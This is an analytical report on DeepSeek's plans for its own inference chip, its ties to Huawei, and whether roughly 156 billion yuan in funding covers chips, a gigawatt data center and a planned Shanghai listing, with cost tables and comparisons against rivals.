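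OpenAI developed its first chip in less time than T-Head took to reach volume production, but with much more help. In June 2026, it unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom, which had worked on Google's AI chips for about a decade. The partners said in October 2025 that they had been working together for 18 months, so they took a little over two years to reach the announcement. Filling data centers with the chip takes longer. According to *Facing US export controls, China's DeepSeek plans to make its own chips* (2026), OpenAI wanted to reduce its dependence on Nvidia and control the whole system behind its products.

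At OpenAI's pace, DeepSeek would have a chip to show in late 2027 if its work really began in mid-2025, or in early 2029 if serious work starts only when it finds a partner. The later date looks more likely, and by then the chip would compete with Huawei's Ascend 970 and 980 rather than the 950DT.

On the day of the Reuters report, The Information reported that another Chinese lab, Zhipu, was also looking into a custom chip for its GLM models. Reuters quoted an analyst who thought DeepSeek was unlikely to sell its chips outside China without access to the best manufacturing.

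### Why build a chip while helping Huawei

DeepSeek is reportedly helping Huawei design its next chips while also planning its own chip, which would replace some of Huawei's. *DeepSeek 進行自研晶片計畫，預估衝擊華為比輝達更嚴重* (TechNews, 2026) predicts that DeepSeek's chip will hurt Huawei more than Nvidia. That makes sense because export controls already keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, while Huawei has about half of the Chinese market, which Reuters values at $50 billion.

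Many Chinese commentators see the chip as insurance. TMTPost calls it a third option, after Nvidia and Huawei, that DeepSeek was forced to take. Liang was already calling the chip embargo the company's real challenge in 2023, according to 陈 (Chen Junda, 2026) in *DeepSeek造芯进展曝出！梁文锋3年前或已战略布局*. Rising prices have since strengthened the argument. Zhidongxi reports that over the four months of the second funding round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300s in China rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries.

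A chip of its own could protect DeepSeek if Huawei raised prices or served larger customers first, but it would be little help in a shortage of SMIC wafers or HBM.

DeepSeek could also run inference on its own chip, which is designed for that, and use Huawei's chips for training, where it most needs Huawei's help. Huawei says its processors already did part of the training of V4-Flash, Reuters reported, without specifying which part. Using two suppliers for different jobs is common, and Google and Amazon both design their own chips while still buying Nvidia's. This explanation fits the evidence best, but Huawei's chips are also better at inference than at training for now, so Huawei would lose the business its chips are best suited to.

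If the project began in mid-2025, it started around the time DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips failed, when DeepSeek had good reason to want an alternative. Its partnership with Huawei has since become much closer. A person close to DeepSeek told Phoenix in December that working closely with Ascend and other Chinese chips was one of the company's priorities this year. Phoenix's long article on DeepSeek and Chinese hardware doesn't mention the in-house chip. The project may have become less important, or DeepSeek may just be keeping it secret.

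The new engineers may also work mainly on advising chipmakers, as DeepSeek has done before. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said on a podcast that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once visited DeepSeek to consult its engineers, who suggested changes to Nvidia's designs. But Reuters' sources said DeepSeek was negotiating with foundries and memory makers, which a company that only gave advice would not need to do.

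A small design team could pay for itself even if it never finished a chip. Huawei might offer better prices or earlier deliveries if it thought DeepSeek could stop buying from it, and DeepSeek's designers could better judge Huawei's proposals. No source has described this as DeepSeek's plan, but it would be cheap because the large costs start only when DeepSeek commits to a foundry and a tape-out. Nobody has reported that it has done either.

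## Whether 150 billion yuan covers the plans

DeepSeek has probably raised enough to buy the 160,000 Huawei chips, put up the buildings for a gigawatt of data center capacity, develop its own chip and run the company for two years. This would cost roughly 90 to 155 billion yuan, and the two rounds brought in about 156.5 billion ($23 billion). Filling the whole site with chips would raise the cost to about 275 billion, far more than DeepSeek has. These cost estimates depend heavily on assumptions.

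### What a gigawatt costs

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus in the United States costs about $41 billion. For a 200-megawatt campus, about two thirds of the cost is for computing equipment and one third is for property and power.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Cooling and other overheads raise the total demand of a site with one gigawatt of servers to about 1.3 gigawatts, so the cost per gigawatt of total power is closer to $30 billion.

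The broker Bernstein estimated in late 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity cost $35 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia's figure was $50 to $60 billion, but Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably basing it on later, more expensive chips. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that a gigawatt in Abilene, Texas, could cost more than $30 billion, IT Home reported.

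| Estimate for one gigawatt | Total | Computing equipment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, US, 2026 | $41 billion | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| Epoch AI, US, 2025 (server power) | $44 billion | $30 billion | $14 billion |
| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | about $20 billion | about $15 billion |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, Texas, 2026 | over $30 billion | – | – |
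| Chinese brokers | at least $24 billion | – | – |

The split in Van Nieuwerburgh's row is the 200-megawatt split scaled up to a full gigawatt. Bernstein's split is based on its figures for a single rack of Nvidia chips.

The Chinese brokers' estimate is 160 billion yuan, and a rough calculation from Huawei's price gives a similar figure. A gigawatt site would hold 430,000 to 530,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would cost 108 to 133 billion yuan at 250,000 yuan each. Cabinets, ordinary processors and networks might add a quarter to a half to that. Chinese operators have typically spent about 20 to 30 million yuan per megawatt on buildings, power and cooling, which is about a third of the American figure or less.

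Together these come to between 155 and 230 billion yuan. Nearly nine tenths of that is for computing equipment, so cheap construction saves DeepSeek relatively little. The Huawei cards alone would cost $16 to $20 billion per gigawatt, which is most of Bernstein's estimate for all the computing equipment in an Nvidia site, and they would provide much less computing power.

### A low case and a high case

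The budget below covers roughly 2027 and 2028, in billions of yuan.

| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 Huawei cards | 40 | 40 | Calculated from reported number and price |
| Other equipment for those cards | 10 | 20 | Assumed: 25 or 50 percent of the card price |
| Buildings and power for a gigawatt | 20 | 40 | Assumed |
| DeepSeek's own chip | 3 | 5 | Low reported, high assumed |
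| Nvidia chips | 10 | 30 | Assumed |
| Salaries and running costs | 8 | 20 | Assumed |
| **Subtotal** | **91** | **155** | Calculated |
| Filling the rest of the site | 0 | 120 | Calculated from an assumed number of chips |
| **Total** | **91** | **275** | Calculated |

The low case assumes the buildings cost 20 million yuan per megawatt. The high case assumes 30 million and adds 10 billion yuan in case DeepSeek has to pay for its own wind farms, solar farms and batteries. A power company could instead build them and sell DeepSeek the electricity.

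The low figure for the chip is AI Chaoweidu's estimate of more than $400 million, and the high figure allows for a second attempt. Even if the true cost were double the high figure, the chip would hardly change the total.

The Nvidia figure is the weakest because no number of chips has been reported. At the reported Chinese price of 19 million yuan for a server with eight B300s, 10 billion yuan would buy about 4,000 chips and 30 billion would buy about 12,000.

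Running costs are easier to estimate. From January to July 2026, DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million, so its costs were about 1.2 billion, or about 2 billion a year at that rate. The low case assumes twice that yearly figure and the high case assumes five times. Salaries alone are unlikely to use up the budget. DeepSeek had about 300 employees in September and was advertising 150 more jobs, according to *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (腾讯科技 [Tencent Tech], 2026). If all 450 people cost 3 million yuan a year each, the company would spend about 1.4 billion a year on them. Electricity for the Huawei order would cost about 1 billion a year.

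The total depends most on how much of the gigawatt DeepSeek fills with chips it owns. The high case adds 320,000 cards at Huawei's September price, plus other equipment costing half as much as the cards. This addition accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the two totals. If this line stays at its low value and every other line is at its high value, the budget comes to 155 billion yuan, which is close to what DeepSeek has raised, though the match is a coincidence.

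DeepSeek couldn't spend the extra 120 billion quickly, because the extra cards would take up about a year of Huawei's 950DT output at the 2026 rate, on top of the existing order. Much of the bill would probably be due after 2028. Leasing part of the gigawatt, as Bloomberg's sources described, would reduce the bill or delay it further.

In the low case, DeepSeek would have about 65 billion yuan left over, enough for even a large crash reserve. So for the next two years, chip supply will probably limit DeepSeek more than funding will.

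### Revenue and the annualized rate

The revenue figure for January to July comes from two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. It was about ten times the revenue for all of 2025, so 2025 revenue must have been under 50 million yuan. Dongcha Beating reported a gross margin of 82.9 percent for DeepSeek's API, the service through which other companies' software uses DeepSeek's models. Serving paying customers therefore cost little compared with what they paid, and most of the company's costs were elsewhere, presumably in research, training, staff and its free chat app.

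By September, DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes the increase partly to higher prices.

An annualized rate projects revenue from a short recent period, often a month, over a full year. A rate of $1 billion means about $83 million, or 560 million yuan, a month. At that rate, DeepSeek would have earned more in one month than in the first seven months of the year. Both figures can be right only if revenue grew very steeply over the summer.

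DeepSeek's 2026 revenue could be much lower than the annualized figure. If it took in 400 million yuan in August and 560 million in each of the last four months, its revenue for the year would be about 3.1 billion yuan, or roughly $460 million, less than half of that figure.

The $1 billion figure is also not a safe forecast of 2027 revenue. API customers pay for what they use and can switch to a cheaper model within days. DeepSeek also cut some prices in September, when it planned to start charging V4-Pro customers the V4.1 Flash price, Securities Times reported. Lower prices may attract more use, but an estimate based on sales before the cut could overstate later revenue.

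Liang seems comfortable with earning less than he could. 孔 (Kong Yuexin, 2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*, quotes him telling investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months. He said doubling the price would barely reduce usage and nearly double revenue. If he is right, DeepSeek could raise much more money from its customers in an emergency. But he was speaking to investors, who would welcome that claim, and doubling the price would make it easier for rivals to win customers.

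The Huawei cards and their other equipment would cost at least 50 billion yuan. To recover that in ten months, in line with his rule, DeepSeek would need revenue of 60 billion yuan a year from those machines, about nine times its September rate. It will use some of its chips for research and free users, so recovering the cost will probably take longer.

At $1 billion a year, revenue would cover the running costs in the low case but pay for very little construction. It would also fall far short of the cost of keeping a full gigawatt running. Epoch AI estimates that an American site with a gigawatt of Nvidia servers costs $8.5 billion a year, including replacing equipment as it wears out or becomes obsolete. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The model uses American prices, so it gives only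 a rough idea of DeepSeek's costs, but a company that fills a gigawatt will need more money long after the site opens.

### The planned listing in Shanghai

DeepSeek's next large source of money is likely to be a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. By mid-July the company was talking to accountants and banks, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. DeepSeek aimed to finish its accounts by the end of December and apply for the listing in late 2026 or early 2027.

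On September 9, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) cites a source who told the *21st Century Business Herald* that CITIC had begun examining the company but had not yet signed a formal coaching agreement. In China, a company usually has to be coached by a securities firm in the duties of a listed business before it can apply to list. The coaching normally lasts at least three months, so DeepSeek would have had to start by the end of September to apply this year.

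Yan Wentao, a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse, joined DeepSeek as chief financial officer in September. On October 22, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was speeding up preparations for a possible listing in early 2027 (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) summarizes the article). On November 19, Yicai still described the listing as a plan, with an application due by the end of 2026 and trading to start in 2027. No report of an application had emerged by early December.

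DeepSeek had not decided how much to raise in its IPO, according to *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (鞭牛士 [Bianews], 2026). Large Chinese companies usually have to offer at least 10 percent of their shares. If DeepSeek issued new shares making up 10 percent of the company after the sale, at the price of the autumn round, it would raise about 67 billion yuan, a little over half of the 119 billion yuan shortfall in the high case.

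An unnamed market insider told Tencent Tech that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing. Ten percent of that would be 150 to 250 billion yuan, enough to fill the site. This is one person's guess, and recent AI and chip listings show how hard such valuations are to predict. Shares in the memory maker CXMT rose 466 percent on their first day in July. Shares in DeepSeek's rival Zhipu fell 84 percent between their June peak and October 20, according to Dongcha Beating.

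Computing won't get all the proceeds either. Sources told Reuters that Liang wanted to use money from the listing to offer core researchers more attractive shares in the company. The site may also affect how much DeepSeek can raise. Industry insiders told *21st Century Business Herald*, in an article that Securities Times republished, that progress on clusters of Chinese chips would directly affect DeepSeek's later funding and its value at listing. A long delay at Huawei could therefore reduce both.

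### How far behind its rivals DeepSeek is

Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned about 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026. ByteDance's budget for that one year roughly matches everything DeepSeek has raised. Both companies' figures are old and probably understate their current plans.

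OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spending far more than DeepSeek has raised. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. According to Fortune, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in a November 2026 filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The companies may not spend all of this, and both will need money they don't yet have. But OpenAI was trying to raise about $30 billion this autumn, according to Kong, and that round alone would be larger than DeepSeek's two rounds combined.

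Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will together spend more than $800 billion in 2026. At that rate, they will spend as much as DeepSeek's $23 billion in less than eleven days.

DeepSeek's funding is large compared with that of other Chinese AI startups. Moonshot raised about 25 billion yuan in July, and Zhipu raised 70 billion Hong Kong dollars (about 60 billion yuan) in July and September, Securities Times reported. DeepSeek has raised nearly twice as much as those rounds combined.

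### How far efficiency can stretch the money

DeepSeek may need less money than its rivals because it has trained a competitive model with far less computing. Pretraining V3 took 2.66 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours on the faster H100 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out five months earlier, and V3 was at least as good on most tests. DeepSeek has kept improving since then, and one of its clusters now processes 155 trillion tokens a day, Kong reports.

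But DeepSeek also pays two to four times as much as an American lab for each unit of computing. Liang estimates that four Huawei cards match one B300, so DeepSeek pays about $149,000 for what a $40,000 B300 might do. DeepSeek's revenue figures suggest that a little over two cards match one Blackwell, which would lower the price to about $83,000. The memory savings in V4.1 Flash may do little more than offset DeepSeek's higher hardware costs.

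Rivals can also copy the methods behind these savings, because DeepSeek publishes its models, technical reports and much of its code. A company with ten times the money could use the same methods and still have ten times the computing power.

Efficiency probably helps DeepSeek most in inference, where a rival's larger budget doesn't make DeepSeek's service worse. Training is harder to economize on, because every lab can spend its savings on a bigger model or more experiments. DeepSeek wants to go from 2 trillion parameters to 8 trillion. If the model still used the same share of its parameters for each token, training it on the same amount of text would take four times as much computing. Global Times expects spending on computing to increase several-fold as Chinese models grow. DeepSeek can afford to train models of that size, but with far fewer failed attempts than Google or OpenAI could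 afford.
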